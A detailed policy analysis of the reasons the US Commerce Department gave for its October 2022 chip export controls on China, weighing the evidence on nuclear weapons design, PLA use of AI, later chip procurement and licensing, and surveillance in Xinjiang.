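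The main change for these 16 was the foreign direct product rule, which BIS applied to all 28 through a new footnote to the Entity List. The rule could now cover chips that TSMC made for them in Taiwan. It applies when a supplier knows that a listed organisation is a party to the sale, even if that organisation is not the buyer.

The separate control on supercomputers applies even to owners that BIS has never listed. It extends to the maintenance, repair and overhaul of any Chinese machine that meets the rule's definition of a supercomputer, and no licence exceptions apply. The preamble gives the example of a replacement part that a company could normally send to China without applying for a licence. If the part is for a supercomputer, the company must apply, and the presumption is that BIS will refuse.

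This was a marked change from the 2015 listing. A copy of the Entity List in the University of Georgia's *Export Control* pages shows that BIS had promised to review applications for the Guangzhou supercomputing centre case by case. BIS thought in 2015 that some sales to the centre might be acceptable, even though it connected the centre with nuclear weapons.

Even so, officials did not make weapons simulation their main argument when they explained the rule. At a public briefing on 13 October, Kendler (2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*) mentioned weapons of mass destruction as something BIS had long tried to control, but chose AI as the area that "clearly illustrates" the concerns behind the new rule. She may have thought the older argument needed no explanation.

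### American chips at the weapons laboratory

Two newspaper investigations published after the rule provide evidence that BIS had not given. In January 2023 Lin and Strumpf reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the country's main nuclear-weapons laboratory, had bought American-designed chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, even though it had been on the Entity List since 1997. They found the purchases in CAEP's procurement documents. Many of the chips went to a laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

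They also searched the academy's published research and found at least 34 papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of those seven were about laser fusion.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the preamble that weapons scientists used American chips, but the quantities were small and the chips modest. One November 2020 tender was for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, only four of them V100s, which are high-end data-centre processors. The work in one of the fusion papers relied on a gaming graphics card. Anyone could buy versions of some of the chips on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and small Chinese companies filled most of the orders.

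The October 2022 rule did little about purchases like these. CAEP is not among the 28 organisations, so the new footnote did not apply to it. The V100 falls below both performance limits BIS set for advanced chips, so ordinary Chinese customers could still buy and resell it. American law had forbidden unlicensed sales to CAEP for 25 years, but the laboratory had bought from resellers. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told the Journal that the restrictions were "insanely difficult to enforce" once the transactions took place overseas.

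BIS could reply that the rule is meant to prevent large supercomputers, even if a laboratory can still buy 49 chips. TianHe-2 needed more than 1,600 times as many, and an order of that size is much harder to hide or to assemble from small resellers. Preventing large machines is a reasonable goal, but it protects American security only if weapons designers need them.

In October 2022, The Washington Post reported more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to dozens of organisations in China's hypersonic and other missile programmes. It identified the sales through Chinese contract documents and interviews with six Chinese scientists. Chinese intermediaries had resold the products, which came from almost 50 American companies.

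Most of the examples in the Post article are software. The Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics bought a program for simulating how air bends and shakes a vehicle in flight. Two Chinese military scientists said the academy had been instrumental in the 2021 hypersonic test, but the Post could not establish whether it had used the program for that test. One Chinese scientist said "we can't do certain things" without American technology.

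That scientist's remark is the best public evidence that American technology improved Chinese missile design, but it supports a control on engineering software at least as well as one on chips. US law already prohibited unlicensed exports of any product to a buyer known to be developing missiles. The sales continued because exporters relied on distributors who did not ask where the software was going or did not disclose it. Ian Stewart of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the Post that companies should never sell sensitive goods through distributors. His *Addressing Gaps in US Export Controls Related to China* (2022) describes the software sales as part of a wider pattern that also included processors for Chinese military computing.

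### China's own supercomputers

BIS cited the 2015 listing as evidence of a threat, but the listing also provides an early test of whether cutting off American chips works. In June 2016, 16 months after BIS acted, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest computer in the world. NUDT, unable to get the Intel parts it wanted for upgrading TianHe-2, designed and used its own.

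China had begun work on the Sunway processors long before the 2015 listing, so the listing did not prompt their development. It may have slowed the upgrade of TianHe-2, but it clearly did not keep China from being a leader in supercomputing. It also gave Chinese laboratories a strong reason not to depend on Intel again.

China also appears to have built exascale supercomputers before the October 2022 rule. In late 2021, trade publications reported that it had two, a new Sunway system and Tianhe-3, both with Chinese-designed processors. China did not enter either in the public Top500 ranking, so outsiders can't be sure of their speeds. That November, though, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a calculation on the new Sunway machine. A year later, BIS still described China as "rapidly developing" exascale capabilities. If the reports were right,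 the rule came too late to stop China from building its first exascale computers.

The rule could still affect future supercomputers. The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* points out that chips designed in China are not always made there, and that Phytium had relied on TSMC's factory. An organisation that loses access to Taiwan has to use Chinese factories, which in 2022 were behind TSMC, and may need more chips and electricity for the same amount of computing. How long that disadvantage lasts depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve, which the controls on chip-making equipment were meant to slow.

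### Do better simulations make better weapons?

The United States designed the warheads in its current arsenal before it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The world's fastest computer in mid-1993, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had a theoretical peak of about 131 billion calculations per second. The four V100 chips in CAEP's 2020 tender could together do about 28 trillion, more than 200 times as many. If designing a modern thermonuclear warhead takes no more computing power than American designers had, China has had enough for many years, and no achievable chip control will take that computing power away.

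Before the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads, its designers could check their calculations with explosions in Nevada. A country that has given up testing must use simulations for some of that checking, which takes much more computing. The American government clearly believes this. It has spent heavily on supercomputers for its weapons laboratories since it stopped testing, and in November 2024 one of these machines, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, became the fastest in the world. Since Washington treats such machines as essential to its own arsenal, it has good reason to think they would be useful to China's.

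This reply shows that large computers are valuable to a nuclear-armed state, but the American laboratories use them largely to keep old warheads reliable. If China does the same, the controls would make Chinese officials less confident in weapons they already have. That might be worth something to the United States in a crisis, but it's a smaller benefit than preventing a new weapon. BIS didn't explain in the preamble which of the two benefits it expected.

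The controls also have a drawback that BIS didn't discuss. If simulation substitutes for testing, taking simulation away gives China a reason to test. China has been expanding its old test site at Lop Nur, although no public evidence links the expansion to chip controls. The United States has far more test data than China and would probably lose some of that advantage if both countries resumed testing.

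The benefit of extra computing is more plausible for hypersonic missiles. Designers consider many shapes and flight paths, and each one they can rule out on a computer saves a wind-tunnel session or a launch. But a shortage of computing would only make a hypersonic programme slower and more expensive, not stop it. China's main aerodynamics research centre has 18 wind tunnels, according to the Post, and the country is free to run as many flight tests as it can afford.

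### The forecast of a doubled arsenal

BIS included only one numerical forecast in this part of its case, and took it from the intelligence agencies. In its annual threat assessment of 9 April 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that China intended "to at least double the size of its nuclear stockpile during the next decade" (ODNI, 2021). BIS quoted this in the October 2022 rule and added that the machines it was controlling make chips that "can be used" in such weapons.

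In 2020 the Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double in ten years, according to Axios' *Pentagon sharply raises estimate of China's nuclear expansion* (2021). That forecast turned out to be too low. Lin and Strumpf give the Pentagon's figure from November 2022. Later estimates appear in the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*, Kuramitsu's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (2025), and Korda's *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026).

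| Date of estimate or report | Chinese warheads, according to the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s |
| November 2022 | More than 400 |
| May 2023 | More than 500 |
| Mid-2024 | More than 600 |
| End of 2024 | Low 600s |

By the Pentagon's estimates, China had roughly doubled its stockpile by late 2022 and nearly tripled it by the end of 2024. The 2020 figure may have been too low, since *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 290 warheads for 2019. But independent estimates for 2026 exceed 580, which is double that number. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600, and *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 620. On either baseline, China doubled its arsenal years earlier than forecast.

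BIS could have quoted a more alarming forecast from the Pentagon, which eleven months before the rule had raised its projection for China's arsenal to as many as 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. In December 2025 the Pentagon still expected China to pass 1,000 by 2030 but found that production had slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compares the slower pace with an earlier estimate of about 100 new warheads a year.

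BIS was right about the number of warheads, but that doesn't show it was right about chips. A country can build more warheads of an existing design without a faster computer, as long as it has plutonium or highly enriched uranium, factories, and missiles to carry them. The nuclear passage in the 2021 threat assessment doesn't mention computing. Zhang, using Chinese-language sources, finds that the buildup draws on warhead designs China had completed before it stopped testing in 1996. In his account, China's leaders expanded the arsenal mainly because they feared that American missile defences and precision strikes could leave them unable to retaliate.

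For the same reason, the recent slowdown is not evidence that the controls are working. More computing would not fix the problems that Korda and the Pentagon describe. Korda points to plutonium as a constraint, because China can't currently produce it in large quantities and is still bringing new reactors into service. The Pentagon's latest report attributes faults such as missile-silo lids that don't work properly to corruption in military procurement.

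Simulation could matter more if China wants different warheads rather than more copies of old ones. The Pentagon believes that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, for use in a limited war. China has also been expanding the plants where it makes warhead components, which Korda thinks could indicate plans to upgrade existing warheads. A laboratory would want a very large computer to design such changes without an explosive test. But Korda adds that Zhang's earlier history of China's nuclear tests suggests that China can probably make smaller, low-yield warheads already.

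## Military decision-making and autonomous weapons

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It made the same claim about autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive electronic warfare". These claims covered the everyday work of the whole People's Liberation Army, while the rule's other military claim, about nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles, concerned design work done by a few laboratories. BIS wrote about these everyday uses in the present tense and cited no source for them.

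This part of the case explains better than the weapons argument why BIS restricted sales to all of China. Officials can identify a weapons laboratory and add it to a list of restricted buyers, but almost any PLA unit might want software that reads intercepted messages, and might buy it from almost any Chinese technology company.

### What AI does in each task

A commander has to work out what is happening, choose a response and give orders before the situation changes. AI can shorten the first step by merging radar tracks, satellite images and written reports into one picture and highlighting what is new. In planning, software can simulate a proposed operation many times under different assumptions to find where it tends to fail. A typical use in logistics is to predict which engine will break down next, based on sensor readings and repair records, so that the spare part arrives before the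 engine fails.

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio waves. A radar sends out pulses and locates objects from the echoes, while a jammer tries to drown the echoes in noise or imitate them. Traditional jammers carry a library of known enemy signals, with a countermeasure for each. But operators of modern radars can change the frequency and pulse pattern in software, and the new signal may match nothing in the library. A "cognitive" jammer compares the unfamiliar signal with others, tries a countermeasure, measures how the radar reacts and adjusts. Radar designers use similar methods to get around jamming, or to pick out a small drone among birds and waves. In signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other transmissions, AI can sort, transcribe and translate far more material than human linguists can.

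Although BIS wrote of "autonomous military systems", none of its examples involves a machine deciding to fire.

These uses don't all depend equally on the chips that BIS controlled. Training an AI system, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well, requires powerful computers. Running the trained system often takes much less computing power. A jammer on an aircraft has to use a small, low-power chip, and in 2022 such chips generally fell well below the rule's limits, so the rule could affect a jammer mainly by making its software take longer or cost more to develop. A headquarters that wants a large language model to read its reports usually needs data-centre chips to run the model as well as to train it. The rule is therefore more directly relevant to BIS's claim about decision-making than to its claim about electronic warfare.

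### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentization" for what BIS was describing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has produced much of the public evidence on the subject. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese doctrine divides the modernization of the armed forces into three overlapping phases, starting with mechanization. In the second phase, informatization, the armed forces use information technology to improve command, strike more precisely and operate in space and cyberspace. The third, intelligentization, adds AI and other advanced technologies. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. He also told it to speed up intelligentization, so the PLA was to pursue the third phase before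 it had completed the first.

Chinese leaders expect intelligentized warfare to involve sensors everywhere, machines fighting machines more often, and a faster pace. According to McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 analysis for CSET, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, many Chinese strategists think the side that adopts AI better will have the advantage, and they hope AI will let the PLA catch up with or overtake the US military. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a related goal of "information dominance", controlling the flow and quality of information while denying an enemy the same control.

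These writings are good evidence of what China wants, but BIS made a claim about what China was already doing, and purchases are better evidence of that than doctrine.

### What the contracts showed before the rule

By October 2022, CSET had published two studies of what the PLA was buying. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy selected 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven kinds of application and checked the results with an AI research assistant, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*.

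CSET's findings match BIS's list fairly well. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. It was also investing more in adaptive radar and other means of jamming and blinding American sensor networks, which its leaders considered especially vulnerable. Some officers had serious reservations about weapons that choose their own targets, but military-affiliated laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use.

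AI accounted for only about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. The researchers estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military did. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" how AI might alter the military balance.

In 2022 CSET researchers could identify 97 individual AI chips in 24 public contracts from 2020. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. The researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Phytium or Huawei's HiSilicon.

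That last finding is weaker than it looks, because armed forces don't publish everything they buy, and The Washington Post had already reported on a military supercomputer with Phytium chips. It is still striking, because the PLA had an obvious reason to prefer Chinese chips, yet its units were publicly ordering American ones.

BIS could therefore draw on public evidence that the PLA was buying AI for several of the purposes in the preamble and ordering American-designed chips. BIS also said that the PLA's decisions were becoming faster and its radar more accurate, but neither study measured this. The government may have had secret intelligence on it, but published none.

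### What the PLA has asked for since

Later studies rely mainly on requests for proposals, the notices in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The data company WireScreen searched more than 3,800 records for mentions of particular chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) describes a network of 374 companies behind the WireScreen records, including state-owned enterprises, commercial intermediaries and shell companies.

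| Study | Records examined | Years covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | 343 AI contracts, from 66,000 records | 2020 | AI in about 1.9% of contracts |
| CSET, 2022 | 24 contracts for AI chips | 2020 | 97 chips, nearly all American designs |
| CSET, February 2026 | Thousands of requests for proposals | 2023–2024 | AI sought for command, cyber operations and intelligence, among other uses |
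| WireScreen, June 2026 | More than 3,800 tenders | 2019–2025 | 540 requests for specific models, nearly half for Nvidia's A100 or A800 |

The WireScreen figures start three years before the rule, so some of the requests may date from when ordinary Chinese customers could still buy these chips. The records also don't indicate whether any controlled chips reached the military, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes, although Costello's title refers to continued procurement. Some of the bidders were firms with a single employee.

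McFaul and Bresnick give the most detailed account of what PLA units want to do with AI. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that could translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another document, the PLA requested a DeepSeek-based command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack". In a further notice, the PLA sought a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

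The first two requests are close to what BIS described in 2022, although BIS can't have had DeepSeek's technology in mind, because DeepSeek did not yet exist. Both are also requests for experiments, and asking for a drone-swarm command system doesn't show that a unit can command a swarm.

Some of the notices specify American hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100s, which BIS had barred from China, for research on modeling objects' electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which affect how they appear to radar and heat sensors. Another notice, two months later, was for a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Renting the computing would have let the unit use American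 chips without buying any.

University records are firmer evidence of actual purchases. Four Chinese universities bought Super Micro servers containing controlled Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. Two of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, are known for military research. Harbin's system, from July 2025, had eight A100s. Commerce had put Harbin on the Entity List in 2020 for trying to acquire American technology for Chinese missile programmes. But these universities also do civilian research, and the purchases alone don't establish which kind the chips were for.

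### From military users to a whole country

BIS could have responded to the PLA's purchases by adding more buyers to its export-control list, but CSET's 2021 study suggests that the list was already far behind. Only 8 percent of the 273 companies that supplied the PLA with AI equipment, or about 22, were on American export-control or sanctions lists. Most of the 273 were private technology companies founded after 2010. Some suppliers' business was to buy foreign components and resell them to sanctioned defence firms and PLA units.

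The PLA also often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy the American-designed chips themselves. The exporter then sees only a civilian customer. For these reasons, CSET concluded in 2022 that controls on particular end users were probably not enough to limit the military's access to the chips.

China's government encourages these arrangements through military-civil fusion, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). In the October 2022 rule, BIS argued that fusion hides a product's final use, but it used this argument to justify only the control on US persons. For the chips, it said only that the presumption of denial reflected the risk of uses contrary to American interests. The same argument fits the chip control, since chip exporters also have difficulty knowing a product's final use,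 and the government had already told Nvidia in August that it was worried about diversion to military users.

If exporters can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, a control that depends on their knowledge will miss some military buyers. But BIS needed a further argument to justify refusing everyone, because that also stops sales to companies with no military business. Whether a blanket refusal is worth that cost depends on how much the PLA loses as a result.

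On the public evidence, the PLA's direct orders are small. A laboratory that wants sixteen chips, or a university that wants eight, can probably get them from a smuggler even under a country-wide ban. Federal prosecutors allege that smugglers sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in spring 2025 (Tian, 2026, *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*). A ban makes such purchases riskier and more expensive, but China's nuclear-weapons laboratory had shown for 25 years that a determined buyer can still get small quantities.

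McFaul and Bresnick make a better argument, which is more about AI models than chips. Chinese companies trained many of the models the PLA now wants, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to smuggle than a handful. If a ban slows DeepSeek and Alibaba, the PLA eventually gets worse models, even if it never uses an American chip itself.

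This argument doesn't depend on hidden end users. DeepSeek is known to use its chips to build AI models, and because it publishes those models for anyone to download, the PLA can use them without a military-civil fusion policy. The control then works by slowing Chinese AI in general, and harm to the PLA is one of many results. BIS came close to this position when it said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI", though it added that it meant uses contrary to American interests.

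PLA units can also download the models that American companies publish. Slowing Chinese model development through chip controls can therefore deprive the PLA of, at most, the difference between the best Chinese models and the best ones it could get free elsewhere. That difference could vary over time, and a model that a Chinese company has adapted to military work may be worth more to the PLA than a better foreign one.

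In 2022 CSET recommended a middle course between blocking sales to named buyers and blocking all sales to China. It proposed controls based on the technical features of high-end chips, which would need allies' support to be effective. It warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American industry. BIS followed the recommendation to use technical features by setting performance limits, but it did not wait for allies. CSET's researchers were less confident than BIS that the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips, which they called a contentious question.

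### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes the premise of the military case for the controls. McFaul and Bresnick report that he has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips or American technology to build its military. A foreign supplier could hide a flaw in a chip or stop selling spare parts in a war, so a careful army would choose domestic chips.

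Huang, who has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, has an obvious interest in the matter, but part of what he says is well supported. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a summary of its chip research, reports that Chinese leaders see their reliance on foreign chips as a strategic vulnerability. Many of the PLA documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology. Beijing has issued guidance meant to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more Chinese chips to run their models, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips.

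McFaul and Bresnick reply that whatever the PLA ought to do, its units keep requesting American chips. They count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents how widely the PLA uses such chips.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Huang's claim is about what the PLA needs, but a laboratory may ask for an H100 because its researchers know Nvidia's software, even if it could manage with something else. The risk of sabotage would also be serious in a missile or a command post, but much less so in a laboratory that models radar reflections. Many of the requests that name American chips are for research and simulation, so the PLA could want them in its laboratories even if it is wary of using them in weapons.

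Huang's claim was also weaker when BIS wrote the rule than it is now. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, but by 2026 Chinese developers were using Huawei's chips even for training. Huang attributes this progress partly to the controls. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his argument that bans force Chinese rivals to innovate and that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology.

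That argument fits badly with his first one. If selling chips makes China's AI companies dependent on American technology, and the PLA uses those companies' models, then the PLA indirectly depends on that technology too. Huang could answer that China's weapons would still run on Chinese chips, and that Washington could use the dependence as leverage. But that leverage would come from being able to cut China off later, and China would have the chips until then.

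### The change of course in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 to China. It wrote the change into regulation on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met certain conditions:

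- The buyer and the use are not military, and no other end-user or end-use control forbids the sale.
- The Chinese customer screens its own users and keeps unauthorised ones from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples to confirm the chips' performance.
- Shipments of the product to China do not exceed half of the shipments to American users, and they do not delay American orders.

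The new policy covered only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments of these chips to China from other countries.

The first two conditions depend on distinguishing military users from civilian ones, which BIS said in 2022 was becoming harder. BIS did not explain what had changed, and did not mention military-civil fusion in its account of the new policy. It wrote that the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

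The H200 licensing policy also relied on Chinese companies to do much of the checking, though military-civil fusion discourages them from keeping the PLA off their servers. The conditions concern who uses the chips, so a Chinese company could meet all of them, train a model on licensed H200s and publish it, and the PLA could then download it.

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day before the rule allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China took effect, lawmakers and witnesses warned that wider access to American chips could strengthen China's AI and armed forces, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said that unrestricted sales would probably let China overtake the United States in an "AI arms race".

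On 19 November 2026 Mast released the licensing records. From December 2025 through May 2026 Commerce approved the export of about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Four of the buyers, which together account for 272,000 of the approved chips, are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have links to China's military.

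| Company | Main business | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Games and social media | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The dates come from a South Korean news report, *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* (정, 2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also reports that some buyers joined the list only after Commerce had cleared their licences. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, was surprised that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies with military links, and doubted that Commerce had reviewed the applications properly. The share is 17 percent if we count only Tencent, which was already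 on the list when Commerce approved the sales.

The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not bar Commerce from granting a company a licence. A listing also does not establish that a company would pass its chips to the PLA. These companies have enormous civilian businesses that could easily use this many chips. That gives no reassurance to anyone who accepts the 2022 argument, though, because military-civil fusion would make military use hard to see inside a large civilian business.

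Commerce defended the approvals by pointing to the extra security requirements in the January rule. Nvidia's applications named several companies that might install the equipment, and the committee noted press reports questioning whether some of them diverted chips. Nvidia had rated the risk as low.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Commerce's records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore good evidence of what the government was willing to allow, but not yet of whether the new checks would have kept the chips from the PLA.

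Some H200s reached an institution that the checks should have excluded. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university with deep ties to the PLA, bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist, according to Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The United States blacklisted the university in 2001 over alleged missile proliferation. Tian recounts that the university recorded the purchase of two chips from a Chinese supplier. Its cybersecurity school had also contracted in January for access to two servers with eight H200s each. Nobody has publicly established how the chips got to China. Licensed shipments were still rare in July, so the sixteen chips in the January contract probably came by another route.

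## Surveillance and human rights

Surveillance was the only one of the four reasons for the October 2022 rule that did not concern China's armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights to monitor, track, and surveil citizens". It linked these tools to chips by saying they depended on "efficient processing of huge amounts of data". It cited no source, as with its claims about the everyday military uses of AI.

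In the Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, mentioned surveillance before military modernization. She said the rule would send a message that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation". In the same release, her superior, Alan Estevez, spoke only of keeping military technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". At the briefing six days later, Kendler named facial recognition but put the military uses first.

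Human rights were also part of the licensing policy, where they mattered more. BIS based its presumption of denial on the risk that China would use the chips against American interests, and it counted "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world" as one of those interests. An official could therefore refuse to license a sale to a police bureau without finding any military connection. When Kendler summarised how officials would review applications, she mentioned "non-commercial uses" and diversion to military users, but not human rights. She may have meant "non-commercial uses" to include policing.

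### The listed surveillance companies

Six of the 28 organisations in the rule make surveillance technology. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are best known for face recognition, iFlytek for speech recognition and Dahua for cameras, while Intellifusion analyses video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) had put the first five on the Entity List in October 2019. The bureau said they were enabling China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in the far-western region of Xinjiang. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added Intellifusion on similar grounds in June 2020.

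The 2019 notice also covered 28 organisations, though mostly different ones. Twenty were part of Xinjiang's police, including a police college. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS appeared to be using the list for the first time against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control.

By default, BIS would refuse licences for sales to the listed organisations, with exceptions such as certain medical products. But the listings covered only a small part of the industry. Millward and Peterson (2020) counted more than 1,400 Chinese companies that supplied Xinjiang's security industry with face, voice and gait recognition and other tracking tools. They found that the listings had not yet significantly held back the few companies they covered, and that Western firms were still selling chips for which China lacked good substitutes.

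In October 2022 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to the six companies and the rest of the 28. The change mattered to companies such as Yitu and Intellifusion, which had designed their own AI chips and needed other companies to make them.

BIS did not do the same to the Xinjiang police or to Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, which it had listed on the same day as Dahua and for the same reasons. In two rounds in 2019 and 2020, BIS had named 37 organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, and 31 of them faced no new limit in October 2022. Hikvision would have been hard to omit if BIS had been choosing by involvement in abuses. Kendler gave a different criterion at the briefing, saying that the 28 were involved in "supercomputer or advanced integrated circuit-related activities". BIS therefore seems to have picked the six companies for tighter treatment because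 of their work on chips, although it had originally listed them because of human rights.

### Training a recognition system and running it

Engineers train a face-recognition system on millions of labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar results. Training is faster on many powerful chips that constantly exchange data, and a company has to train each version of the system only once.

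Running the system is much easier. The software turns each face on camera into a short list of numbers and compares it with the lists on file. A city with 10,000 cameras has many faces to compare, but it can process each camera's pictures separately, so it can buy cheap chips as it adds cameras or buy cameras with chips built in. The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, and police can monitor camera feeds with chips that have neither capability.

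The controls are more relevant to training, but China's surveillance companies did not need controlled chips for that either. Nvidia released its first chip above the limits, the A100, in 2020, after Chinese companies had trained the systems that police were already using in Xinjiang. Controlled chips would let these companies train new versions faster, or train larger models that do more than recognise faces, but the abuses that led BIS to list the companies took place without such chips.

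### The evidence before the rule

The best-known case is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the facility had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016. Its computers searched for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. They could process more footage in a day than a person could watch in a year. Two data centres run by the security forces stood next door, according to the Technology Times version of the article. Intel and Nvidia said they had not known of any misuse.

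In *Letter to Bob Swan, Chief Executive Officer for Intel*, Rubio and McGovern (2020), both members of Congress, demanded an explanation. They wrote that the centre was the world's 135th most powerful supercomputer and that public information linked it to "predictive policing", the use of data to pick out people who might commit crimes or protest. They sent a similar letter to Nvidia.

The Urumqi centre is the closest match in the public record to the surveillance BIS described in the preamble, because it combined American chips, a supercomputer and the monitoring of a persecuted minority. But the main controls in the October 2022 rule would not have covered it. Only a handful of computers in the world reached the 100-petaflop threshold in 2019, and the centre's machine, ranked 135th, was far below it. Its Nvidia chips were older than the A100 and fell below the chip limits. The rule would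 have affected the centre mainly through its builder, Sugon, which was among the 28 organisations, but BIS had listed Sugon for its military ties and its work on exascale computing.

In September 2025 the Associated Press published a much broader investigation, based on leaked emails, government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) reported that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years. Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until sanctions ended the work.

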